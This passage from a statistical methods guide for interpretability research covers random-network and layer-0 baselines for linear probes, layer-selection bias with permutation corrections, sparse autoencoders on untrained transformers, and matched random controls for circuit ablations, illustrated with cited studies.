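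**Places.** In the third experiment, the paper averaged the activation vectors of the small model Pythia-160m over the tokens of each place name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the average. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average location. This time the 100 randomized networks kept their trained embeddings.

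The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Parts of names are probably enough for this, since "San" and "-ville" are more common in some regions than in others. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

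A slight improvement can amount to 25 standard deviations because the unit is the spread among random networks, which can be tiny. If their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations. Such a difference is reliable, but it isn't necessarily large.

The paper concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what the embeddings contain. To establish this, a researcher has to compare the trained layers with the embeddings (layer 0) as well as with the random layers, because the random layers had lost some of the information in the embeddings. A trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random layers at 0.38 and still be worse than the embeddings at 0.45.

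### A label that no single word reveals

The paper suggests that a property that isn't linearly decodable from the tokens would make a useful contrast. Leung (2026) compares one such property with ordinary sentiment in a blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*. The demonstration is small and informal, and uses logistic regression probes on averaged activations from Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer Google model.

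Leung first trained a probe to classify the adjective in a fixed template as positive or negative, using 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts. The test adjectives didn't occur in the training prompts, but the probe still scored 100% at layer 0. Trained embeddings place "glorious" near "wonderful", so the probe could generalise from one to the other. Accuracy stayed at 100% in almost every layer and fell to 96–98% in the deepest ones. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 might have concluded that the network computed the sentiment there.

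For the second task, Leung added negation, so "wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not". The accuracy with 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts was as follows.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

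With 64 prompts, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so the scores at layers 1 to 3 are hard to distinguish from chance, but the rise from layer 4 onwards is clear.

We can prove that no linear classifier on word counts solves this task. Say the rest of the sentence contributes $b$ to the score, the positive adjective $p$, the negative adjective $q$ and the word "not" $r$. A score above zero means "positive". To get all four combinations right, the classifier needs

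$$b + p > 0, \qquad b + q + r > 0, \qquad b + q < 0, \qquad b + p + r < 0 .$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2b + p + q + r > 0$. Adding the other two gives $2b + p + q + r < 0$, which is a contradiction. Averaging the embeddings leads to the same contradiction, since we can multiply each score by the number of tokens in its sentence.

A linear classifier could still get three of the four combinations right, so its maximum accuracy is 75%. Logistic regression normally scores lower because each word has the same average count in both classes, which makes zero weights optimal, as they were for the scrambled vectors earlier. As expected, Leung's bag-of-words classifier scored at chance.

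Both of Leung's probes beat a shuffled-label control, although only the second task required combining words. For plain sentiment, the gap between real and shuffled accuracy peaked at 0.73. If the real probe was perfect, the control must have scored about 0.27, which is well below chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels sometimes score this way on real test pairs. A perfect probe would beat a control at chance by only 0.50, so the 0.73 gap exaggerates the probe's advantage.

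Chance accuracy at layer 0 doesn't prove that the network had to learn the combination during training, however. If $a$ is 1 for a positive adjective and $n$ is 1 for "not", then

$$a \oplus n = a + n - 2\max(0,\, a + n - 1).$$

A single hidden unit that sets negative values to zero can make XOR linear. An untrained transformer has thousands of nonlinear units with random weights, and its attention carries some information about "not" to the adjective's position, so a probe might compute the XOR from these. Leung did not test an untrained network, so the experiment shows that the layers made the combination readable but not that training was necessary.

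### Matching what the text classifier receives

A text classifier is a fair baseline only if it receives the same text as the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* asked language models how much responsibility or blame each person in a story deserved, and probed their activations for five properties, such as whether the person acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. The text baseline used TF-IDF on three- to five-character strings from the story. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the probes beat this baseline at most layers. The paper doesn't claim this for the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, although their probes also beat the shuffled-label baseline.

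The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The first is that the TF-IDF features come from the story alone, so they are the same whichever character a question is about. In one of the study's stories, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier carry out an artillery strike that injures workers in a building. The platoon leader and the soldier know about the workers, but the general doesn't. When asked whether each of them could have foreseen the harm, the baseline has to give the same answer three times, so it gets at most two right.

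The probe also read activations after the model had written out its reasoning, just before it gave its judgment. If the model had written that the general was unaware of the workers, the text would already have contained the answer. A fairer text baseline would include the question and the generated reasoning. Alternatively, both methods could stop at the end of the prompt, where the study also probed.

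To limit memorisation of the invented stories, the study tested its probes on types of scenario missing from the training set. This is sensible, but it also makes the task harder for TF-IDF. A TF-IDF classifier trained on stories about companies cannot match their terms to laboratory terms with the same meaning, whereas the network's embeddings may already relate them. A layer-0 baseline would show how much of the probe's advantage over TF-IDF comes from these word relationships. A stricter test would combine the embeddings with the text features.

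### Excess separability

Braun built a combined baseline of this kind to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. It joins four sets of features:

- the average layer-0 activation
- TF-IDF on short strings of characters
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text

One ridge probe uses all four together. Excess separability is the balanced accuracy of the probe at layer $\ell$ minus that of the baseline probe:

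$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{surface}} .$$

$\Delta_\ell$ can be positive even when the activations contain nothing that the surface features don't. Braun tested this on simulated activations with 96 dimensions, in which the two sets of questions differed only in their surface features, so the true excess was zero. With 96 surface features, the baseline scored 0.652, and a test of the largest $\Delta_\ell$ gave false positives 3% of the time. With 1,200 surface features, the baseline fell to 0.570 and the false positive rate rose to 99%.

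The larger baseline did worse because it had to find the same signal among many more features with the same number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues' estimated gain has the same weakness, and the permutation test doesn't correct it. When the labels are shuffled, both probes score about 50%, so their difference is close to zero even if a weak baseline has inflated it with the real labels. Adding surface features can therefore make false positives more likely, even though the control looks stricter.

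Braun's solution was to test how accuracy changes with depth. Give each layer a weight $w_\ell$, with negative weights for early layers and positive ones for late layers, so that the weights sum to zero. Then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{surface}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{BA}_\ell ,$$

and the baseline cancels out, along with its error. But surface features can themselves become easier to decode in later layers. When Braun simulated a 50% increase, this test gave false positives 72% of the time.

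To correct for that, Braun measured the same depth curve on two groups of questions that differed in their surface features and that the model had not trained on, then subtracted this second curve. This worked in simulations, but on real Pythia models the estimated correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. Including this uncertainty raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method then found no contamination even in models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

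### Conditional probing

Subtracting a layer-0 score can also understate how much new information about the label a later layer contains, because that layer may have lost some that was in the embedding. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, the embedding contains only the first, and layer 12 contains only the second. A probe on either layer reduces the uncertainty from two bits to one, so the difference is zero, although all of layer 12's information about the label is new.

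Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both vectors at once. If $h_0$ is the baseline and $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average loss that probes from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, the information that layer $\ell$ adds is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell \to y \mid h_0) = \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h_0) - \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h_0, h_\ell).$$

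In the example, the embedding alone leaves one bit of uncertainty and the two vectors together leave none, so layer 12 adds one bit. Conditional probing is therefore the formal version of a layer-0 baseline. With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

The measure resembles Pimentel and colleagues' gain but takes the probe's limits into account. With an unrestricted probe, adding the word's identity to a vector that already determines it would change nothing. But a linear probe may be unable to extract the word from layer 12, and supplying the embedding separately keeps this from lowering the layer's score. However, the larger joint probe may need more data.

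### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Untrained networks also test methods that don't start from labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. Researchers use it to search for concepts that they didn't specify in advance. One common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

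where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each unit in $z$ is called a latent. If a latent is active only on texts about cooking, say, researchers may interpret it as the network's representation of cooking.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They set $k$ to 32 and used 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. They repeated this on the networks saved before training and on two randomized versions, one with the trained embeddings and one without. The random weights in these two versions had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.

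Heap and colleagues tested whether each latent was interpretable by having a large Llama model read examples of text that activated the latent and write an explanation. The model then received passages with certain tokens marked and had to use the explanation to tell which passages had the right tokens marked. They scored 100 latents per autoencoder by AUROC.

For Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, and the autoencoders reconstructed both networks' activations about equally well by the usual measures. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. A researcher who looked only at these metrics could therefore mistake latents from a random network for evidence of learned concepts.

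In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network a new random vector for every token occurrence, so that "dogs" no longer had the same embedding each time. Interpretability fell to near chance. This suggests that the scores come from the stable link between words and vectors, which the random networks had kept and this control removed. With that link, an autoencoder on a random network can find a latent for a particular word, and a language model can easily write and check an accurate explanation such as "active on the word dogs".

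To see whether the latents responded to more than single words, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. If a share $p_v$ of the total falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise, which is consistent with latents that respond to one or a few words.

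The interpretability score is still useful for checking whether an explanation matches what activates a latent, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same metrics on randomized networks. How well these metrics separate trained from random networks may depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others on chess-playing transformers, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that many meaningful concepts in language are already sparse in the input, because any given word is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input.

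Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because a latent that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy. The control with random vectors had consistently high entropy, even though its latents were almost impossible to explain.

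## Comparing the chosen layer with arbitrary layers

A probe at layer 12 can outperform baselines that use the input text or an untrained network, yet a probe at layer 20 may do just as well. The random-layer baseline tests whether the choice of layer mattered.

### Retraining the probe at other layers

1. Fix everything except the layer: the type of probe, the examples, the split into training and test sets, the token position, and the tuning budget (how many settings the researcher may try).
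2. Draw another layer, or another set of layers if the probe reads several at once. The set must have the same size as the chosen one, because a linear probe on four layers has four times as many weights as a probe on one.
3. Train a new probe there and score it on the same test examples.
4. Repeat, then report where the chosen layer ranks and how far it is above the average.

If the researcher tries twenty penalty strengths at the chosen layer and only the default elsewhere, part of the gap comes from tuning.

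For single layers, researchers can usually test every layer and publish the full curve of results instead of drawing layers at random, because one forward pass produces the activations of every layer. Random draws are useful for sets of layers, which are too many to test in full.

Applying the old probe to the new layer without retraining is a different test. Write $\Delta$ for everything the network adds to the residual stream between layers $\ell$ and $m$. A probe with weights $w$ from layer $\ell$ then computes

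$$w^\top h_m = w^\top h_\ell + w^\top \Delta .$$

The old probe keeps working if $\Delta$ changes little along $w$. If $\Delta$ shifts all examples equally along $w$, accuracy at a fixed cut-off may drop sharply, but AUROC stays the same because the ranking doesn't change.

Suppose the network rotates the vectors between the two layers, so that $h_m = R\,h_\ell$ with $R^\top R = I$. A retrained probe can use the weights $Rw$ and reproduce the old outputs exactly, but the old probe computes $w^\top R\, h_\ell$, which may be unrelated to the property. The old probe may therefore fail only because the two layers represent the property along different directions. Success is more informative because it shows that the property can be read from the same direction in both layers.

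### Why most layers score well

Because information persists in the residual stream, a retrained probe can often find it many layers after the one that wrote it, though the signal may weaken. Suppose layer 6 separates two equally common classes by 4 units along some direction, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The best cut-off classifies $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ of examples correctly. If later layers add independent noise with the same standard deviation, accuracy falls to $\Phi(4/(2\sqrt{2})) = 92.1\%$. A probe that can read the added noise from other coordinates and subtract it would lose less accuracy.

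A small gap between the chosen layer and random layers therefore means that the information is available across much of the network's depth, not that the probe reads surface features. In Leung's negation task, which no linear classifier on word counts can solve, accuracy reached 100% by layer 8. If it stayed there for the rest of the 26 layers, a randomly chosen layer would score about 92% on average.

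A large gap between the chosen layer and arbitrary layers doesn't rule out surface features, because they may be easier to read at some layers than at others. The layer-0 score is a baseline for the input and belongs on the same plot as the other layers' scores, but the shape of the curve can't replace a text baseline.

### What a rank can and cannot show

Shuffling examples gives a p-value because every assignment of labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. No comparable hypothesis makes layers interchangeable, since layer 30 receives the output of layer 29, neighbouring layers share most of their content, and the network has done little to combine words by layer 1. Ranking the chosen layer against the others therefore describes the network but does not test significance.

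If the chosen layer ranks first in a network with 32 layers, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, which is below 0.05 but applies only to the hypothesis that the researcher picked the layer at random. Anyone who knows that middle layers tend to work well can beat a random pick without analysing the network.

Sets of layers seem to offer a finer scale, since there are

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$$

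ways to choose four layers from 32. But these sets overlap heavily and still come from only 32 layers. Exactly one set in eight contains any given layer. About one in three contains that layer or one of its two neighbours, provided it isn't at either end. If a single depth did nearly all the work, thousands of random sets would match the chosen set, and a rank of 1 in 35,960 would reflect small differences among them.

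### Six layers of a hallucination detector

Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and several groups have trained probes to detect them. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods, including their own, DRIFT. DRIFT averages the activations over a response at each of four layers, then gives a logistic probe the differences between these averages, along with measures of the differences' size and angle. It uses layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

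They also trained single-layer versions. The table gives AUROC on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with plausible wrong answers, and HaluBench, which contains free-form answers from several domains.

| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| 48, 56, 64 and 68 together | 0.729 | 0.915 |

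On TruthfulQA, the best single layer scores 0.718 and the six layers average 0.681. Choosing the layer well helps, but the average layer still achieves 83% of the best layer's gain over chance (0.5).

However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu had already chosen four of the six layers, so the sample is not random and overrepresents the upper half. If we join the six points with straight lines, a layer drawn at random between 16 and 68 would score about 0.671 on average, which widens the gap to 0.047. The untested layers below 16 and above 68 could change the gap further.

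Noise also creates a gap between the best layer and the average. For six equally good layers with independent errors, the expected maximum is 1.27 standard errors above the average. The four-layer probe's confidence interval, 0.703 to 0.753, implies a standard error of about 0.013, so noise would produce a gap of about 0.016. The gap from noise would be smaller still because layers tested on the same examples make similar errors. Part of the observed gap is therefore probably real, and the steady rise up to layer 64 also suggests this.

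Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only baseline, which compares the words in the answers, scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA. That is higher than the average layer and only 0.028 below the best one. This result, rather than the small gap between layers, is the reason to suspect that the probe relies on surface features of the wording.

The chosen set of four layers beats the best single layer by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench, but other sets of four might do so too, so the table doesn't show whether this particular set matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu credit the choice of upper layers for the performance of such probes, partly because a simpler version of DRIFT that just joins the activations did equally well. This comparison shows that the probe doesn't need the differences between layers, but it can't show that the probe needs upper layers, because both versions read them.

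Two kinds of control sets would test the choice:

- **Same spacing, different depth.** Moving the whole set up or down keeps the distances between its layers. In an 80-layer network there are 60 possible placements, including the original. If the original beats the placements lower down, depth matters.
- **Same depth, different layers.** Replacing each layer with a random one from a narrow band around it keeps the depth nearly constant. If the original beats these sets, the exact layers matter.

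Comparing four chosen upper layers with random sets drawn from the whole network doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of choosing those particular layers. The chosen set could beat most of the random sets just because its layers are deep, even if any other four upper layers would have done as well.

The token position made at least as much difference as the layer. SAPLMA, an older method, reads one layer at the last token, and its best point estimate on TruthfulQA was 0.751, using layer 56. Averaging the same layer over the response gave 0.709. This 0.042 difference is larger than the 0.037 difference between the best and the average of the six layers.

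### The best depth varies with the model and the task

The layer that works best in one model may not predict which works best in another. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of three models, using the last token of an answer supplied by the benchmark. The table gives the layer with the highest AUROC for each model.

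| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FEVER | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 17 |

On the first three datasets, the peak lies between 41% and 56% of the way through Llama and Mistral, but around 70% of the way through Qwen. Differences of one or two layers mean little because each test set contained only about 80 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03 on a single split. Aiersilan averaged three runs, but also estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset.

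Aiersilan points out that the peak at layer 32 for the synthetic facts is arbitrary, because many late layers reach an AUROC of about 1.000. A probe with hidden layers peaked at layer 28 on the same data. The perfect scores may also be partly due to repetition. The 200 true items come from only 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets, so a random split would put many of the same facts in both the training and test sets.

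HaluEval shows why a wide plateau across layers needs a text baseline. The dataset pairs correct and hallucinated answers to the same question, and Aiersilan's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on it in all three models. In Llama, AUROC stayed near 0.998 from about layer 12 to layer 24. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.98 on HaluEval from wording alone, and when they had the model write its own answers, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Comparing layers would not have revealed this problem, since the wording is available at every layer.

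*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found later peaks, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt asked whether a medical answer was correct, and the probe read the last token before the model's yes or no. Late layers may do well because they already hold the model's reply. In these two models, the probability the model assigned to "Yes" detected errors about as well as the probe did. The plateau was again wide. The study probed every second layer, and typically eight of them, around half, had confidence intervals overlapping the best layer's.

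Across these studies, the best layer in 8-billion-parameter Llama models ranges from 41% to 91% of the way through the model, depending on the task in the prompt and the token probed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the same depths, 60% to 85%, for all twelve of their models. A fixed range protects against choosing the layer by its test score, but may miss the best layer in some models.

How the examples are constructed can matter even more than the choice of layer. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan reports 0.914, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's three supervised probes scored between 0.628 and 0.664 on the same model. The difference of at least 0.25 is more than twice the 0.107 between the best and worst layers in the 80-layer model. The studies used different subsets of questions, splits, token positions and layers, so we can't attribute the difference to any one of these.

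### Choosing the layer by its test score

The best test score across many layers is partly luck, so the researcher should choose the layer on separate validation data and then test that layer once.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the difference. They probed networks that process EEG recordings of brain activity. For each network, they took the stage with the best validation score, $\hat{s}$, and compared its test score with the best test score at any stage:

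$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}} .$$

They did this for six models, each with both trained and random weights, on three benchmarks, which gives 36 comparisons. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

This penalty is an upper estimate of the luck involved. Let $\mu_s$ be the score that stage $s$ would get on unlimited test data. If the validation data are independent of the test data, then

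$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_s M_s^{\text{test}}\big] \;\ge\; \max_s \mu_s \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat{s}}] = \mathbb{E}\big[M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}\big].$$

The first gap is the part of the highest test score that is due to luck. The second is the loss from choosing a stage that isn't really the best, which happens more often when the validation set is small or contains different people. The penalty is the sum of the two gaps.

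Averaged by benchmark, Jeon and colleagues' published values give the largest penalty, 0.075, on a test of Alzheimer's disease with 159 short recordings from four people. The penalty was 0.016 and 0.011 on two tests of imagined movement, with 1,152 and 2,600 recordings respectively. The tasks differ in other ways, and one uses accuracy instead of AUROC, but the pattern is what we would expect if chance affects results more on small test sets.

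Choosing a layer by its test score can also reverse a conclusion. Researchers often ask whether an intermediate layer is better than the output layer. If they choose the layer by its test score, it can't score below the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, the layer that Jeon and colleagues chose on test data scored above the output layer, while the one they chose on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. For the model LuMamba on the Alzheimer's test, switching to validation data turned an advantage of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

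Other peaks survived, the largest of them in a model that Jeon and colleagues built themselves. An early stage of that model beat the output by 0.202 on one of the movement tests. With random weights the advantage was still 0.183, so most of it comes from the architecture rather than training. Validation data can't separate the effects of architecture and training, so they recommend plotting the untrained network's curve beside the trained network's.

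The search often covers more than layers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) probed seven models while they answered 500 trivia questions, and reported the best AUROC over five token positions at the optimal layer. The smallest Pythia model has 12 layers, so the search could cover 60 candidates. That model answered 48 questions (9.6%) correctly. With so few positives, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the best of 60 independent useless probes would score about 0.60, which is higher than the reported 0.583. Real layers and positions aren't independent, which lowers the expected maximum, but the score is still weak evidence of any signal.

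The bias strengthens Roy and colleagues' main result, because even with the best layer and position, probes did worse than a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own words in the five largest models, by 0.023 to 0.101. They also added the probe's direction at the best layer for detection, at six different strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers in any model. They intervened only at that layer and at one position, so we don't know whether an arbitrary layer would have done better.

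Choosing the best layer can distort a comparison between two scores even when both are far above chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* chose the best layer using the held-out questions. It then reworded those questions in other styles and chose a new layer for each style, and AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.160. For a different set of exam questions, it kept the layer chosen on the original ones. Only the original score benefits from luck in that choice, so the drop of 0.21 is slightly too large. The curves are flat enough that luck is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

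### The distribution of the best shuffled score

The medical study's real scores, 0.733 to 0.802, come from the best layer in each model, so we should compare them with shuffled-label scores at the best layer rather than the mean over layers. The shuffled-label scores averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at the best layer in one case. The real scores are still higher, but the weakest model's margin is 0.111 over that shuffled maximum, compared with 0.245 over the mean.

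To turn this into a test, we repeat the search for the best layer in every shuffled run:

1. Score every layer with the real labels, and call the highest score $T_0$.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use that same permutation at every layer.
3. Retrain and score the probe at every layer, and keep the highest score, $T_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $b = 1, \dots, B$.

The p-value has the same form as for a single layer:

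$$T_0 = \max_\ell s_\ell, \qquad T_b = \max_\ell s_\ell^{(b)}, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B+1}.$$

The ranking argument behind the single-layer p-value still applies, because we compute the maximum in the same way for every labelling. The null hypothesis is now that the labels are unrelated to the activations at all layers. The layers needn't be exchangeable or independent, because we permute only the examples.

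Using one permutation for all layers preserves the relation between them. Imagine a network whose 32 layers are exact copies. A common permutation gives all of them the same shuffled score, so the maximum equals the score of any one layer. That is correct, since searching through copies gives luck no extra chances. Separate permutations would treat the copies as 32 independent attempts, and the null maxima would be too high. At the other extreme, if the layers really were independent and we tested each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be

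$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\% .$$

Real networks lie between these extremes, and the common permutation adjusts for this without an estimate of how similar the layers are.

This often gives a more sensitive test than multiplying p-values by the number of layers. With Jalal-Kamali's 20 layers and 200 shuffles, it lowers the smallest possible corrected p-value from about 0.10 to 0.005. Comparing each layer's real score with the same list of maxima gives every layer a p-value that accounts for the search. The shuffles take little compute for ridge probes, because Braun's shortcut needs only one stored matrix per layer and one multiplication per shuffle.

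Shuffled scores may vary more at some layers than at others. Most of the maxima then come from the most variable layers, and a real but modest effect at a stable layer can go unnoticed. We can correct for this by measuring each score in standard deviations from its own layer's mean before taking the maximum. We should compute the mean and standard deviation from the real and shuffled scores together, so that we treat the real labelling the same way as the shuffled ones.

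Each shuffled run must repeat the full search that the researcher did with the real labels. If the reported probe is the best over five token positions and 24 layers, each $T_b$ is the maximum of 120 scores. The shuffle must also preserve the structure of the data. In the medical questions, each fact has one correct and one wrong answer, so the shuffle should swap the two labels within each fact with probability 1/2, independently of the other facts.

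A small p-value from this test means that at least one layer is related to the labels. The highest score is still inflated, so the score of the layer selected on validation data remains the better estimate of performance. The test also can't show that the best layer is better than the others, because shuffling the labels pushes every layer's score towards chance and so removes the scores we want to compare.

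To compare two layers, we keep the real labels and look at the test examples on which their probes disagree. Suppose a researcher chose layer 20 using validation data and wants to compare it with layer 10. On 100 independent test examples, the layer 20 probe gets 80 right and the layer 10 probe gets 74. Only the layer 20 probe is right on 12 examples, and only the layer 10 probe is right on 6. If the two probes were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be the right one in each of these 18 disagreements. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, would then occur about 24% of the time, so a six-point lead is not good evidence that layer 20 is better. With 1,000 examples and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 60, which would almost never happen by chance.

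## Circuits compared with random components

A circuit consists of many components, often in several layers, so the matching control is a random set of components. A good result on a test of sufficiency or necessity may depend mostly on the number of components. For instance, keeping half of a network's attention heads might preserve a behaviour no matter which half is kept.

1. Measure the behaviour with everything outside the circuit overwritten, or with the circuit itself ablated.
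2. Draw a random set with the same number of components. Repeat the measurement with the same test inputs and the same type of ablation.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and report how many random sets preserve the behaviour at least as well, or damage it at least as much, as the circuit does.

### Matching layers as well as size

A circuit can beat random sets of equal size just because its heads are in influential layers. For example, suppose a network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and ablating any first-layer head lowers accuracy by five points while ablating any other head has no effect. Ablating a circuit of four first-layer heads then lowers accuracy by 20 points. A random set of four heads contains only a third of a first-layer head on average, so ablating it lowers accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. The gap is 18.3 points, but ablating any other four first-layer heads would have lowered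 accuracy just as much as ablating the circuit.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) avoids this by drawing random heads from the circuit's own layers, matching the number in each layer and excluding heads in the circuit. A further control ablates every head in those layers to show the total damage they can account for.

In one experiment, Xu trained a small model with eight layers of 16 heads on children's stories mixed with questions about a codeword that appeared earlier in the text. In four first-layer heads, the effective number of directions that each head's output covered rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25 as the model learned the task. Xu chose these heads based only on this rise, without using the answers, and then ablated them.

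| Ablated heads | Accuracy on codeword questions |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| The four chosen heads | 15.1% |
| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 12.9% |
| All 32 heads in the last two layers | 82.6% |

Comparing the chosen four heads with four others from the first layer rules out the layer as the cause of the gap. A comparison with heads from the last two layers would also have shown a large gap, but the difference in layer could have caused it. Ablating the whole first layer was hardly worse than ablating the chosen four, so the other twelve heads added little to this task.

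### How many random sets to draw

One random set can give a misleading result. Xu also tested the model on harder questions, with longer gaps and distracting text, where its accuracy was 22.1%. Ablating one random control set of first-layer heads raised accuracy to 34.0%, while ablating another lowered it to 20.4%. A researcher who tried only one of these sets might have concluded that removing arbitrary first-layer heads helps, or that it makes little difference.

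The same problem affects Xu's test of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sequences of the form A B … A with B, and got 16.1% right. Ablating six chosen heads lowered this to 0.85%, while ablating six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%. Xu describes the chosen heads' effect as about four times larger, but the drop in accuracy was only 2.8 times larger.

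Xu recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large, but considers single draws adequate for the cases in the paper because the effects were small. A loss of a third is not small, so this case needed more draws. As with shuffles, the number of draws limits the p-value, which can't be below 0.5 with one random set or 0.17 with five. Reaching 0.05 takes 19. There is no shortage of sets to draw, since the chosen heads include three in one layer, two in another and one in a third, and each layer has 12 heads. The number of matched sets without overlap is

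$$\binom{9}{3}\binom{10}{2}\binom{11}{1} = 41{,}580 .$$

A group of heads can clearly outperform random components even if some of its members matter little. When Xu ablated the six heads one at a time, performance fell by 5 to 10 points for three of them and by at most one point for the other three.

### Five hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into five statistical tests. They applied them to circuits from earlier research:

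- **Induction**, in a two-layer transformer, repeats a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.
- **Docstring**, in a four-layer transformer, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI)**, in GPT-2 small, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than**, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
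- **Two Tracr circuits** come from transformers that a compiler built from short programs, so the correct circuit is known.

Here the components are edges, the connections between heads, MLPs, inputs and outputs. The table gives each null hypothesis in words.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40–60% of inputs | Both Tracr circuits |
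| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than 90% of randomly added edges | Both Tracr circuits, induction, possibly docstring |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | All four discovered circuits |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | All four, or all but docstring, depending on the random circuits |

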